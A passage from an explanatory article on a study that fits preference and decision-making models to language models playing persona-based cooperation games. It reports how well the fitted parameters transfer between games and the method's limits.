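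In all three games, the model that estimated both preferences and decision-making predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that fixed the preferences at their intended values and fitted only the decision-making. It also generally predicted better than a version that assumed nearly perfect planning and fitted only the preferences.

The researchers then used the numbers fitted in one game to predict play in another, without refitting, and compared these predictions with those for an agent that followed its persona's instructions almost perfectly. The transferred numbers correctly predicted the model's choice more often in most cases, including every prediction of the collective-risk dilemma. They did slightly worse for Qwen in the common-pool dilemma, and for Muse in the public goods game when the numbers came from the common-pool dilemma. Numbers from the collective-risk dilemma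 gave the best predictions for the other two games. Results were more mixed for the final outcomes for the players and the environment, where every prediction from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game was worse than the comparison.

This is good evidence that something carries over between games, but not necessarily that the models have stable preferences of their own. The prompts for both games included the same persona, so a model could have interpreted an instruction in its own way and applied that interpretation both times. The study also used only one wording for each persona and each game.

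The utility function is also limited because it depends only on the final totals, so it can't represent a preference for rewarding a generous partner or punishing a selfish one. If a model had such a preference, the method would have to attribute its effects to altruism, inequality or noise. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their function restricts the motives they can detect, and that fitting preferences and decision-making together doesn't guarantee a unique way to separate them.

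They also told each model what rule its partner would follow, and when fitting the numbers they assumed that the model planned accordingly. Rosa doesn't know what rule Tom follows, and language models that meet in a market or a negotiation usually won't know each other's rules either. An observer of those models would also have to estimate what each one expects its partner to do, because otherwise the observer could mistake a model's wrong guess about its partner for a preference.
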